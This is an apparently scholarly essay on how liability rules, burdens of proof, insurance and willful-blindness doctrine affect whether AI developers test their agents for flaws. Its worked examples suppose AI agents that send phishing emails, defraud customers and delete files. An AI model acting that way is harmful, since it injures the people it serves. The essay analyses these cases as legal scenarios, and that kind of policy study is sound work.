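American courts have applied something like the true state rule. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, notes that courts often judge a design using information that came only from the product's later use, as in the asbestos litigation, although the law on this is unsettled. The paper's 1998 version compared hindsight with a state-of-the-art rule, which judges manufacturers by the scientific knowledge available at the time. According to Goeschl and Pfrommer, it showed that either rule can lead to too much or too little care, except that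 a state-of-the-art rule gives manufacturers the right incentive to invest in safety devices before a product goes on sale.

The European product liability directive includes a defence for defects that could not have been discovered. This defence resembles a state-of-the-art rule, so it may work better before release than after. The directive partly makes up for this by also taking into account what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product.

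Judging a design by what is known at trial can also excuse a careless developer. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that all the evidence at the time supports, but by the time of the trial new research suggests that the safeguard was not worth its cost. *Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* argues that the developer should still be liable, and proposes that in some cases a manufacturer should pay if its design was unreasonable given the evidence at either time. When the article appeared, no one had sued on this basis in any reported case.

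Courts also excuse ignorance when they refuse compensation for unforeseeable harm. This makes some sense, because the threat of liability cannot deter a developer that thinks an accident is impossible. But the law partly determines what developers foresee. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, argues that people have more reason to learn about unlikely harms if they are liable for them, and that the law should excuse only risks that are too expensive to foresee. This rule would excuse a developer for skipping the $15 million test but not the $5 million one.

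Ben-Shahar also notes that people may know an activity carries risks they haven't identified, as when someone hands a loaded gun to a child. Giving an untested agent access to customers' bank accounts seems similar. The developer may not have thought of the particular fraud the agent commits, but it could have guessed that something might go wrong.

### Where a shifted burden fits

Shifting the burden of proof does not change the standard a court uses to judge a developer's care. If the standard is actual knowledge, a developer that never tested can meet its burden by showing that it had no evidence of danger, unless the court finds willful blindness. If the standard is what the developer should have known, the developer has to show either that a reasonable company would have skipped the test or that its own care would have been adequate whatever the test showed.

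Shifting the burden of proof matters a great deal under this second kind of standard. In the example, complete negligence works because an untested developer always pays. But suppose injured people have the burden and can show in only four cases out of ten that the developer skipped the test. The untested developer then pays $10 million on average, less than the $12.5 million testing would cost, so it does not test. Testing becomes worthwhile only if injured people win more than half of these cases. If the developer has the burden instead, it will lose nearly all such cases.

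Some careful developers will also lose because they cannot convince the court. If a developer that tested and took proper care lost one case in ten, it would pay $13 million on average instead of $12.5 million. If it lost every case, it would pay $17.5 million, as it would under strict liability. A negligence rule with a shifted burden therefore lies between complete negligence and strict liability, as long as the court judges developers by what they should have known. The developer would run the $5 million test anywhere in that range.

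A developer might also run the $15 million test, because if it skipped the test, it would have to persuade the court that the test was not worth running. If it expected the court to reject that argument more than nine times out of ten, running the test would be cheaper, assuming the results settled the matter.

Ben-Shahar describes a related proposal by the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein to make a party liable for an injury of uncertain cause if that party created the uncertainty or had the best opportunity to prevent it. Companies would then have a reason to collect evidence, and courts could apply the ordinary rules once the evidence existed. The proposal also explains the case of the two hunters who fired at the same time, since each had either caused the injury or made it impossible to tell who did. An AI developer can usually log its agent's actions more cheaply than anyone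 else, so the proposal would often make the developer liable if there was no log.

### How insurance can make ignorance pay

So far, the developer in the example has had no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to Shavell's model and assume that injurers dislike risk. They find that learning is always worthwhile under strict liability if insurance is unavailable, but may not be if insurance is available.

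If insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out, a developer that doesn't test its agent can pay a $25 million premium and have no further costs. If it does test, there is a three-in-four chance that the agent is safe and the developer pays only the $5 million for the test. If the agent is dangerous, the insurer will charge $100 million without the safeguard or $20 million with it. Adding the safeguard is then the cheapest option, at a total of $55 million including the test, the safeguard and the premium.

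Testing still saves $7.5 million on average, but it replaces the developer's fixed bill with a gamble between $5 million and $55 million. If avoiding the gamble is worth more than $7.5 million to the developer, it will not test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble *classification risk*. Insurance makes ignorance attractive because it protects a developer that hasn't tested from both the accident and the chance of turning out to be a bad risk.

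How much this matters depends on the developer, since a large company might not mind a $50 million swing in its costs but a start-up might not survive it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite evidence that insurance absorbs nearly all liability in some fields, including a study that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay with their own money. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also note that insurers usually renew policies every year and may charge more after an accident, which restores some of the incentive to take care.

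In the model, a developer that chooses ignorance under strict liability also makes the best choice for society. Its victims receive full compensation either way, so the gamble affects only the developer. This conclusion does not carry over well to AI, because money cannot fully compensate for a death and a developer may go bankrupt before it has paid everyone.

Complete negligence encourages testing somewhat more. A developer that tests and buys any necessary safeguard owes no damages, so it pays $5 million if it needs no safeguard and $35 million if it does. Testing saves it $12.5 million on average, so it would have to be more risk-averse to prefer not testing. Under an actual knowledge rule, insurance makes no difference, because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing whether or not it tested.

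Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe an insurance policy that removes the gamble under strict liability. Every developer pays the same premium, which covers the average harm that remains after proper care and the average extra cost of making dangerous products safer. In the example, these are $5 million and $7.5 million, so the premium is $12.5 million. A developer that tests, finds that its agent is dangerous and installs the safeguard receives a $30 million rebate. A developer that tests therefore pays $17.5 million in total, including the cost of the test, whatever the result. Without testing, it would still pay $25 million for ordinary cover, so it chooses to test.

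Such a policy could be difficult to offer. The developer would have to commit to it before testing, because a developer that already knew its agent was safe could find cheaper cover elsewhere. The insurer would also have to check that the developer ran the test and installed the safeguard. Lando's *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule* adds that, under strict liability, insurers cannot exclude carelessness in general and must specify each careless act they exclude. This can be prohibitively expensive when there are many such acts, as there surely are in AI development.

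Insurers may not know who has tested, so a developer with a bad result could pretend it never tested. In earlier work on accident frequency, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that learning is worthwhile in this situation, but they warn that hiding results this way can change which policies insurers will sell.

### Risks that only use reveals

In Shavell's model, a test can reveal the danger before release. Goeschl and Pfrommer consider technologies whose risks become clear only when enough people use them. They cite a study claiming that clinical trials missed serious adverse effects in more than half of approved drugs.

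For instance, suppose a hospital would gain $10 million from using a new medical agent for a year. The agent has an even chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $30 million of harm even with a $2 million safeguard. Under strict liability, the hospital would expect to pay $17 million for the safeguard and damages, so it would not use the agent. If all hospitals did the same, nobody would find out whether the agent was safe. Under negligence, a hospital that bought the safeguard would owe no damages and would gain a net $8 million. The expected net cost to society in the first year would be $7 million per hospital, but if the agent proved safe, every hospital could use it from then on.

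Goeschl and Pfrommer prove that in cases like this, where the immediate benefits do not justify any use of the technology, negligence beats strict liability once the stakes are high enough. As benefits and harms grow, the value of what society learns rises faster than the cost of learning it. The court sets the standard of care so that only the users with the most to gain take part, and only as many as are needed to reveal the risk. If the immediate benefits do justify some use, strict liability is better when the stakes are high, because enough people will use the technology without encouragement.

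This is a weak argument for excusing AI developers in general. OpenAI alone keeps tens of billions of chat logs, so developers hardly lack the users they need to learn about their models. Goeschl and Pfrommer also assume that everyone can see whether the technology has caused harm. The victim of an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved, so society could learn little from its use unless the developer monitored it and shared the results. And releasing a model to see what happens is unreasonable if it could cause a catastrophe. The argument works better for specialised products that nobody would otherwise launch.

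### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for American states to adopt. The bill would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Such harm includes a hundred deaths or five hundred substantial injuries in a single event or within a year, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, although states could change that figure.

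American courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as using explosives. Shavell (2018) explains that the activity must be highly dangerous even with reasonable care and must also be uncommon, though he argues that the second requirement is a mistake. Since AI is now widely used, a court might refuse to apply strict liability to it. The bill avoids this problem by declaring that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous.

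Under the bill, a developer generally gains nothing by arguing that it did not know about a danger. It cannot defend itself by claiming that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It also cannot avoid the bill by never measuring its model's abilities, because the bill applies to models capable of catastrophic harm, and causing such harm shows that a model is capable of it.

As an exception, developers that publish their models' weights are liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes that occur within five years of release. A court would probably decide what was foreseeable by asking what a reasonable developer would have known, but plaintiffs could still use a developer's own test results against it. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has some reason to avoid tests that might reveal a catastrophic risk. A legislature could remove that reason by deleting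 the words "reasonably foreseeable".

The bill sets no rules on insurance, but it might restrict it by accident. It voids any contract term that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a frontier developer against liability under the bill. This clause seems intended to stop developers from passing their liability on to business customers, but read literally, it also covers ordinary liability insurance. If courts read it that way, developers could no longer rely on insurance to protect them when they don't look for failures. But victims could then claim only against the developer's own assets, which may be far smaller than the harm, and this limit weakens the incentive to test for the worst disasters.

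The injured people would still have to prove that the model caused the harm and that the total reached one of the thresholds. This is easy if a single attack kills two hundred people, but much harder if a model contributes to a hundred separate deaths over a year. In the second case, the developer's monitoring records may be the only evidence that connects the deaths.

The bill leaves smaller harms to existing law. A person who lost their savings to a phishing agent would normally have to sue for negligence, as they do now. The bill would therefore encourage developers to look for ways their models could cause a catastrophe, but would do much less to make them look for ways their models could enable everyday fraud.

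## Counting the evidence that looking creates

In his model of testing, Shavell assumes that a test does not change the injured person's chance of winning. But real tests leave transcripts, scores and emails that can be used as evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing blame for harm by AI systems, notes that American courts have long admitted a company's own safety reports and risk analyses as proof that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. A developer deciding whether to test therefore has to consider the risk that these records will be used against it, as well as the price of the test.

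### Monitoring employees

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) raised this problem about companies that monitor their employees. Under the traditional American rule, a company is strictly liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them. Monitoring reduces the company's liability by deterring some of these crimes, but increases it by helping the government detect and prove those that still happen.

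Monitoring deters some offences but makes the rest more likely to be detected. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) calls these the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect. In its example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the government detects one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one penalty. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the government detects half of the offences, so the company expects to pay one and a half penalties, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the penalty doubles the expected liability in both cases, so no penalty is large enough to make monitoring worthwhile.

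A company may still have too little incentive to monitor even when monitoring reduces its liability. In a second version of the example, monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three. The company now expects to pay two-thirds of a penalty instead of a whole one. If the penalty is three times the harm, to make up for the two in three offences that escape detection, the company saves an amount equal to the harm from one offence, even though monitoring has prevented three.

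The problem arises only with measures that produce evidence. Arlen and Kraakman think strict liability works well for measures that only make misconduct harder, such as better security at a drug warehouse. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a filter that blocks phishing emails without storing them. The developer might learn much more about its agent from a monitor that records every attempt, but strict liability would favour the filter.

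Arlen and Kraakman propose making liability depend on whether the company monitored properly. If proper monitoring removes all liability, a company that monitors pays only for the monitoring, while one that doesn't still expects to pay a full penalty. They ultimately prefer a composite rule that reduces, but doesn't eliminate, liability for companies that monitor. Courts would have to decide what proper monitoring is, but Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

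There is little evidence on the size of the liability enhancement effect. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, found few empirical studies. The one she cites reports that companies that told the US securities regulator about corrections to their accounts were significantly more likely to face sanctions. That study concerns reporting a problem, which comes after finding it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that companies with cyber insurance have buried the findings of security breach investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and predicts that the same will happen with AI.

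### Why strict liability and negligence both fall short

Arlen's argument relies partly on employees fearing punishment. An AI agent can't go to prison, so monitoring it is useful mainly because the developer can fix the failures found. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) study a problem closer to the AI developer's, in which a company doesn't know what harm it is causing and has to investigate before it can stop the harm.

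One example is the Coors Brewing Company, which found during a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have known about.

In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a company pays *i* to investigate and learns that it is causing harm *h*, which it could eliminate at cost *c*. The authorities detect the harm with probability *q* if the company has investigated, and with a lower probability *r* if it has not. Society wants the company to fix every harm that costs less to fix than it causes. It also wants the company to investigate whenever

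*i* < average of (*h* − *c*) over harms worth fixing,

where a harm that is not worth fixing counts as zero in the average.

Under strict liability, a company that has investigated will make the right decision about fixing if its expected penalty equals the harm. The penalty must therefore be *h*/*q*. But a company that has not investigated faces the same penalty with the lower probability *r*, so it expects to pay only (*r*/*q*)*h*. It will investigate only if

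*i* < average of ((*r*/*q*)*h* − *c*) over harms worth fixing, minus average of (1 − *r*/*q*)*h* over the rest.

Suppose a factory has a leak that does $3 million of harm. The authorities will detect it 30% of the time if the factory investigates and 15% of the time if it doesn't. The penalty is $10 million, so the factory expects to pay $3 million if it finds the leak and leaves it, but only $1.5 million if it never looks.

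The extra private cost of investigating comes from leaks that are not worth fixing. If a repair would cost $5 million, the factory should leave the leak alone, so finding it changes nothing for anyone living nearby. But finding it raises the factory's expected penalty from $1.5 million to $3 million.

The private benefit is also too small when the leak is worth fixing. If the repair costs $1 million, finding and fixing the leak saves society $2 million. The factory saves only $500,000, because it spends $1 million to avoid an expected penalty of $1.5 million. This shortfall would remain even if every leak were worth fixing.

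If the two kinds of leak are equally likely, society should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the investigation. Under strict liability, the factory would refuse to investigate even if it were free, because it would lose $500,000 on average by doing so.

A negligence rule removes the extra cost, since a court would not penalise the factory for leaving a leak that was too expensive to repair. But the benefit of investigating is still reduced. The factory would save only $500,000 when it found a leak worth fixing, so it would pay at most $250,000 for an investigation worth $1 million to society.

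### Higher penalties for not investigating

Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark remedy is a higher penalty for companies that did not investigate. The factory would pay $10 million if it had investigated and $20 million if it had not. Its expected penalty for an unrepaired leak would then be $3 million either way, and it would be willing to pay exactly $1 million to investigate. A company that investigates gets the lower penalty whether or not it fixes or discloses what it finds.

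A presumption against developers that failed to look works in a similar way. Expected liability is the chance of losing multiplied by the amount at stake, and the presumption raises the chance of losing rather than the amount. For the factory, doubling the chance of a penalty from 15% to 30% would have the same effect as doubling the penalty.

The presumption doesn't require damages larger than the harm, which courts may be reluctant to award. However, it only helps people who sue. If nine out of ten victims never learn which company's agent robbed them, even a presumption that guaranteed victory in court would make the developer pay for only a tenth of the harm. A higher penalty could make up for the lawsuits that victims never file.

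Both remedies require someone to find out whether the developer investigated. Pfaff and Sanchirico doubt that a regulator could usually observe this. A court could have the developer prove that it investigated, which is easier for the developer than for anyone else, but a careless court might accept a token test.

*Presumption of Negligence* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2024) argues that legal presumptions affect how much people invest in producing evidence as well as how carefully they behave. It suggests that lawmakers choosing a presumption should consider who is the "best discovery-bearer". A developer that already logs its agent's sessions seems an obvious candidate. However, *A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) finds that strong presumptions in favour of plaintiffs reduce careless behaviour but lead to more lawsuits, so the best presumption has to balance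 the two.

### Inferring whether a company investigated

Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose penalties that do not require the regulator to know directly whether the company investigated. One depends on how the regulator detected the violation. Investigations often leave documents, so detecting a violation through a company document suggests that the company investigated.

In their example, the regulator detects 30% of violations by companies that investigated and 15% by those that did not. Revealing documents contribute to 70% of detections in the first group and 20% in the second. The table shows the resulting chance of each kind of detection.

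| | Detected with a revealing document | Detected without one |
|---|---|---|
| Company investigated | 21% | 9% |
| Company did not investigate | 3% | 12% |

The regulator fines a company one-third of the harm if it had the help of a document and eight times the harm if it did not. Pfaff and Sanchirico state that the expected fine then equals the harm whether or not the company investigated. This seems to be a mistake, because their figures give 79% of the harm for a company that investigated and 97% for one that did not. The method works only if the lower fine is corrected to one and a third times the harm, which makes both expected fines equal the harm.

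Counting the evidence that looking creates would be harder in private lawsuits. If a developer's red-team report reduced the damages from eight times the harm to one and a third times the harm, a victim with enough other evidence would keep the report out of court. A regulator that doesn't keep the money has less reason to do this.

Another proposal is to lower the penalty for violations that companies disclose. In the factory example, the penalty would be $3 million for a leak the factory disclosed and $20 million for one the regulator discovered. A factory that had found a leak would rather disclose it than face a 30% chance of paying $20 million. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies might confess to minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones.

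Their last proposal, *inverse negligence*, adds a penalty for harms that the company would have prevented if it had known about them. The factory would pay $10 million for a leak that was too expensive to repair, but $30 million for one it could have repaired for $1 million. If the factory investigates, it repairs the cheap leaks and never pays the extra $20 million. If it does not investigate, it expects to pay enough extra to offset both distortions, so it would also be willing to pay exactly $1 million for an investigation.

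Under the usual rules, a company does worse in court if it knew about a harm and did nothing. Inverse negligence punishes a company for not knowing about a harm that it would have fixed if it had known. The court must estimate what a repair would have cost, but it does not have to find out what the company knew. If an AI developer's agent deletes files and the developer then fixes the flaw with a two-day patch, the flaw was probably worth fixing. But developers might delay such patches if courts used them to increase damages.

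All of these proposals need an estimate of how much investigating increases the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest asking industry for data, since companies complain about the effect. A legislature regulating AI would have few past cases to draw on.

### A worked example with an AI developer

The figures in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new agent has a flaw that will do $100 million of harm. Looking for the flaw costs $2 million and always reveals it if it exists. Fixing it costs $20 million and prevents all of the harm. If the developer finds the flaw and doesn't fix it, victims win in court 60% of the time, because they can use the test results. If the developer never looks, they win 15% of the time.

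Society is better off if the developer looks. Looking replaces an expected harm of $10 million with an expected cost of $4 million, made up of $2 million for the test and a 10% chance of spending $20 million on the fix.

A developer that never looks for the flaw expects to pay $1.5 million in damages (10% × 15% × $100 million). If it looks and finds the flaw, it will choose the $20 million fix over an expected $60 million in damages. Looking therefore has an expected cost of $4 million, made up of $2 million for the test and $2 million for the fix (10% × $20 million), so the developer doesn't look. It wouldn't look even if the test were free, because the expected cost of the fix alone is more than $1.5 million.

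Now suppose the court presumes fault if the developer did not look, and victims of such developers win 70% of the time instead of 15%. Not looking now costs the developer $7 million, so it looks. The break-even point is a 40% chance of victims winning, where not looking costs $4 million, the same as looking. A presumption that was easy to rebut and raised victims' chances only to 30% would not change the developer's decision.

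If the burden shifts only when the developer knew about the flaw, the rule doesn't affect a developer that never looks, so not looking still costs $1.5 million. Looking still costs $4 million because the developer would fix any flaw it found.

The burden could also shift whenever the agent causes this kind of harm, as it might under a malfunction rule. Suppose victims then win 80% of the time whether or not the developer looked. Not looking costs the developer $8 million and looking costs $4 million, so the developer looks, and the court does not need to determine whether it did.

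| Rule | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Does the developer look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim bears the burden | $1.5m | $4m | No |
| Burden shifts if the developer did not look | $7m | $4m | Yes |
| Burden shifts if the developer knew | $1.5m | $4m | No |
| Burden shifts if this kind of harm occurs | $8m | $4m | Yes |

These results assume the fix is affordable. If the fix cost $150 million, the developer would leave the flaw in place and face a 60% chance of paying $100 million. Looking would then cost $8 million on average, so the developer would look only if a presumption gave victims more than an 80% chance of winning.

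In that case the test wastes money, at least if the developer will release the agent anyway. But a developer rarely knows beforehand whether it can fix what it finds. Suppose half of these flaws cost $20 million to fix and the other half cost $150 million. Looking is then worthwhile for society again, since it costs $8 million, against $10 million for not looking. Looking costs the developer $6 million, so the break-even point for the presumption is 60%.

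What triggers the shift matters more in this mixed case. If the burden shifts when the developer knew about the flaw, and victims of such a developer win 90% of the time instead of 60%, looking costs $7.5 million and ignorance still costs $1.5 million, so the rule makes looking less attractive. If the burden shifts because of the harm, and victims win 80% of the time in every case, looking costs $7 million and ignorance costs $8 million, so the developer looks.

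Punitive damages can eliminate the incentive to look that a presumption creates. Suppose the flaw is not worth fixing and a winning victim receives an extra $100 million in punitive damages if the developer knew about it. Looking then costs the developer $14 million, while not looking costs at most $10 million, even if victims of developers that never looked always win. For the presumption to work, a legislature would need to limit punitive damages for developers that find a flaw and have a good reason for not fixing it.

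The model also leaves out the option of withholding the agent from release. Suppose the fix costs $150 million and the agent would earn $30 million. A developer that finds the flaw would withhold the agent, giving up $30 million to avoid $60 million in expected damages. Looking now costs $5 million, and the presumption needs to give victims only a 50% chance of winning. The test again benefits society, because it keeps a dangerous agent off the market.

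A developer might still release an agent that it should withhold. If the agent would earn $80 million and do $100 million of harm, releasing it is profitable because victims win only 60% of the time. The test results increase the victims' chances of winning, but not enough to stop the release.

### Developers that cannot pay

So far, we have assumed that the developer can pay the full $100 million. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because they cannot lose more than they have.

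If the developer in the example can pay only $30 million, the presumption that gave victims a 70% chance of winning no longer gives it a financial reason to look. Not looking costs the developer an expected $2.1 million (10% × 70% × $30 million). Looking costs $3.8 million, because a developer that found the flaw would leave it in place, risking an expected $18 million in damages rather than spending $20 million on the fix.

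A stronger presumption does not help, because even if victims always won against developers that never looked, not looking would cost the developer only $3 million. With the original 70% presumption, looking is cheaper only if the developer has at least about $57 million in assets.

Like Ramakrishnan, Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. But letting the $30 million developer prove that it took care doesn't help here, because the fix would remove all of the harm and leave no liability to escape.

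Requiring the developer to carry $100 million of insurance could help. If the insurer could check whether the developer had looked for the flaw and fixed it, it would charge nothing for cover if the developer had done so and $7 million otherwise. The developer would then prefer to spend $4 million on looking and fixing. But if the insurer could not check, it would have to charge every developer the same premium, and the incentive would disappear. Developers with few assets are unlikely to buy this much cover voluntarily. Shavell notes that a company with $30,000 that insured itself for $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses it would otherwise never have to pay.

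How many AI developers are in this position depends on the size of the accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but that many start-ups could not. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors. His figures are from mid-2025, so individual companies' finances may have changed considerably.

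Trout doubts that limited assets are the main reason developers take too little care. The standard model counts only what a company owns now and ignores the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share may matter at least as much as limited assets. This objection is reasonable for the largest developers, but it is less reassuring about a start-up that expects to fail unless it releases its agent soon.

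Very large penalties can also weaken the incentive to look. In *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue that when a single offence can destroy a company, and monitoring cannot prevent every offence, the company may decide that monitoring is not worth the cost. They discuss the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which went out of business after it was convicted in 2002 of destroying documents related to its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

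Suppose that a developer sells ten agents, each with an independent 30% chance of causing a ruinous lawsuit, and that looking for flaws would halve this chance. Looking would reduce the probability that at least one agent ruins the company only from 97% to 80%. If each lawsuit instead led to damages that the company could survive, looking would halve its expected damages.

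## Testing whether willful blindness law closes the gap

The calculations so far assume that a developer that never tested its agent doesn't know about its flaws, but a court might disagree. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they already believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. These requirements are strict, and many developers that never look for flaws would not meet them. Under a rule that depends on what the developer actually knew, those developers could still be safer not knowing.

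### A hidden compartment and a deep fryer

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case of Charles Jewell, who had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive the car north. The friend thought it didn't sound right and refused. Jewell looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, and found no drugs. He noticed an odd empty space in the trunk but did not investigate it.

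The law punished only people who *knowingly* imported or possessed the drug, and Jewell testified that he hadn't known it was there. The trial judge told the jury it could still convict him if his ignorance was entirely the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge and that drug traffickers would make full use of a rule that accepted it as a defence.

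Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented with three colleagues. He objected that the jury could convict without finding that Jewell thought the car probably contained drugs. In his example, a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to carry it home without learning what is inside, and he has done nothing wrong. The Ninth Circuit's later model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, addresses this objection by requiring both awareness of a high probability that drugs were present and deliberate avoidance of the truth. Jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was merely careless or foolish.

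The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a civil lawsuit in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, available on FindLaw). SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where they had no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's design. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying its fryers to an American company that undercut SEB's price.

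SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge of the infringement, but that willful blindness satisfies this requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must personally believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court contrasted this with recklessness, which means merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and with negligence, which means not knowing of a risk that one should have known about.

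A lower court had ruled against Pentalpha for deliberately disregarding a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too easy to meet, because a known risk may be well short of a high probability and someone can be indifferent to a risk without trying to stay ignorant of it. Pentalpha still lost, because the Court could see no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. Kennedy, who had since joined the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter.

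An AI developer could copy Pentalpha's tactic by hiring an outside firm to test its agent for fraud without telling the firm that it had already received complaints about phishing emails. A court could easily treat a clean report obtained this way as evidence against the developer.

### Three developers that did not test

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each release an agent that sends phishing emails, and none of them has tested for fraud.

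Alder had scheduled a fraud evaluation. Before it began, an engineer noticed the agent drafting phishing emails in several unrelated sessions and warned the head of product that the agent would almost certainly do the same after release. The head of product believed the warning, cancelled the evaluation and told staff not to raise the subject again. Birch has never had a budget for evaluations, and nobody there has thought about fraud. Cedar's managers have read that AI agents sometimes deceive people and steal from them, but they have seen no sign of this in their own agent.

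Alder is probably willfully blind. Its conduct resembles an example in Sarch (2019), *Criminally Ignorant*, in which the head of a car company suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. He turns down an internal investigation, spends the money on a new headquarters instead and orders his advisers never to mention the matter again. Sarch, a legal philosopher, concludes that the executive's ignorance would not be a defence to a charge of aiding the fraud.

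Alder would be more likely to escape liability if the engineer's warning had been weaker. If she had seen a single suspicious email and put the chance of a serious flaw at one in four, Alder might have been reckless, but it would not have believed that the flaw was highly probable. The developer in the earlier example of a $5 million test faced the same chance of danger. Judged only by its actual knowledge, it paid nothing if it skipped the test, and willful blindness law would not change its decision.

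Requiring a high probability is a particular problem for AI because some of the most serious risks are unlikely. Sarch thinks that a 30% or 40% suspicion can be enough for willful ignorance, and that the necessary level may depend on how much harm is at stake. On this view, a court might expect a developer to investigate even a small chance that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The *Global-Tech* test does not adjust the required probability for the size of the harm.

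Alder might also offer an innocent reason for cancelling the evaluation, such as a tight launch schedule. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this matters. Some find willful blindness only if the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later, while the Ninth Circuit does not require this motive. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) discusses Sarch's example of a drug company that declines to study a danger to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from many others who need it. Even if this decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that knows its drug will harm those patients. A company with a useful medical agent could make a similar argument.

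Birch would probably not be found willfully blind. It did not believe that its agent was likely to commit fraud, and its lack of a budget for evaluations is hard to describe as a deliberate attempt to avoid a fact that nobody had considered. At most it was negligent, which is not enough under *Global-Tech*. The outcome might be different if Birch's managers had refused to fund evaluations because they were fairly sure what the results would be.

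In *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017), Sarch argues that criminal law does too little about professionals who recklessly remain ignorant of their clients' fraud. He proposes that someone who does this repeatedly could, in some cases, be as culpable as someone who knows. His proposal might cover a company that released five agents in a row and ignored grounds for suspicion each time. It would not cover Birch, because recklessness requires some awareness of the risk.

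Cedar's position is closer to that of the child with the package. Its managers know that some agents commit fraud, but a court would ask whether they believed it was highly probable that *this* agent did. They may sincerely believe their training methods have solved the problem. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, that belief would protect them even if it was unreasonable, so an overconfident developer may be safer from liability than a worried one. Cedar would face a greater risk of liability if its managers knew that nearly every agent built on the same underlying model had sent phishing emails.

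The evidence against Alder exists only because an engineer noticed something and reported it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a new company to avoid early trials. The doctrine makes it dangerous for a company to stop investigating after a bad sign, but gives it little reason to look for problems before one appears.

### When knowledge matters in civil cases

Most people injured by an AI agent would not need to prove willful blindness, because negligence depends on what the developer should have known. The doctrine matters mainly for claims that require actual knowledge. A person is generally liable for aiding and abetting a wrong only if they knew about it. If a criminal used Cedar's agent to empty a victim's bank account, the victim could not win such a claim against Cedar just by showing that it should have noticed. Some rules for online platforms also depend on knowledge.

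The doctrine would also matter if a legislature made knowledge the trigger for shifting the burden. Alder's victim could then argue that willful blindness satisfied the trigger, while Birch's and Cedar's victims probably could not. The statute should specify whether willful blindness counts, since Kennedy objected in both of his dissents that judges should not substitute another state of mind when a law requires knowledge. Simons cites a Minnesota law on environmental crimes that addresses this in its text. It allows knowledge to be established by evidence that someone took affirmative steps to shield themselves from relevant information.

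Punitive damages also depend on the defendant's state of mind. In California, the injured person must generally prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must usually have had that state of mind. Conscious disregard is closer to recklessness than to knowledge, so Alder might owe punitive damages even if it did not think the flaw was highly probable. Birch, which never thought about the risk, would be much less likely to owe them.

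Courts often don't need the willful blindness doctrine in product liability cases. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, makes sellers responsible for reasonable testing before they market a product and treats them as knowing what that testing would reveal. Not having the results therefore doesn't protect a seller that skipped the tests.

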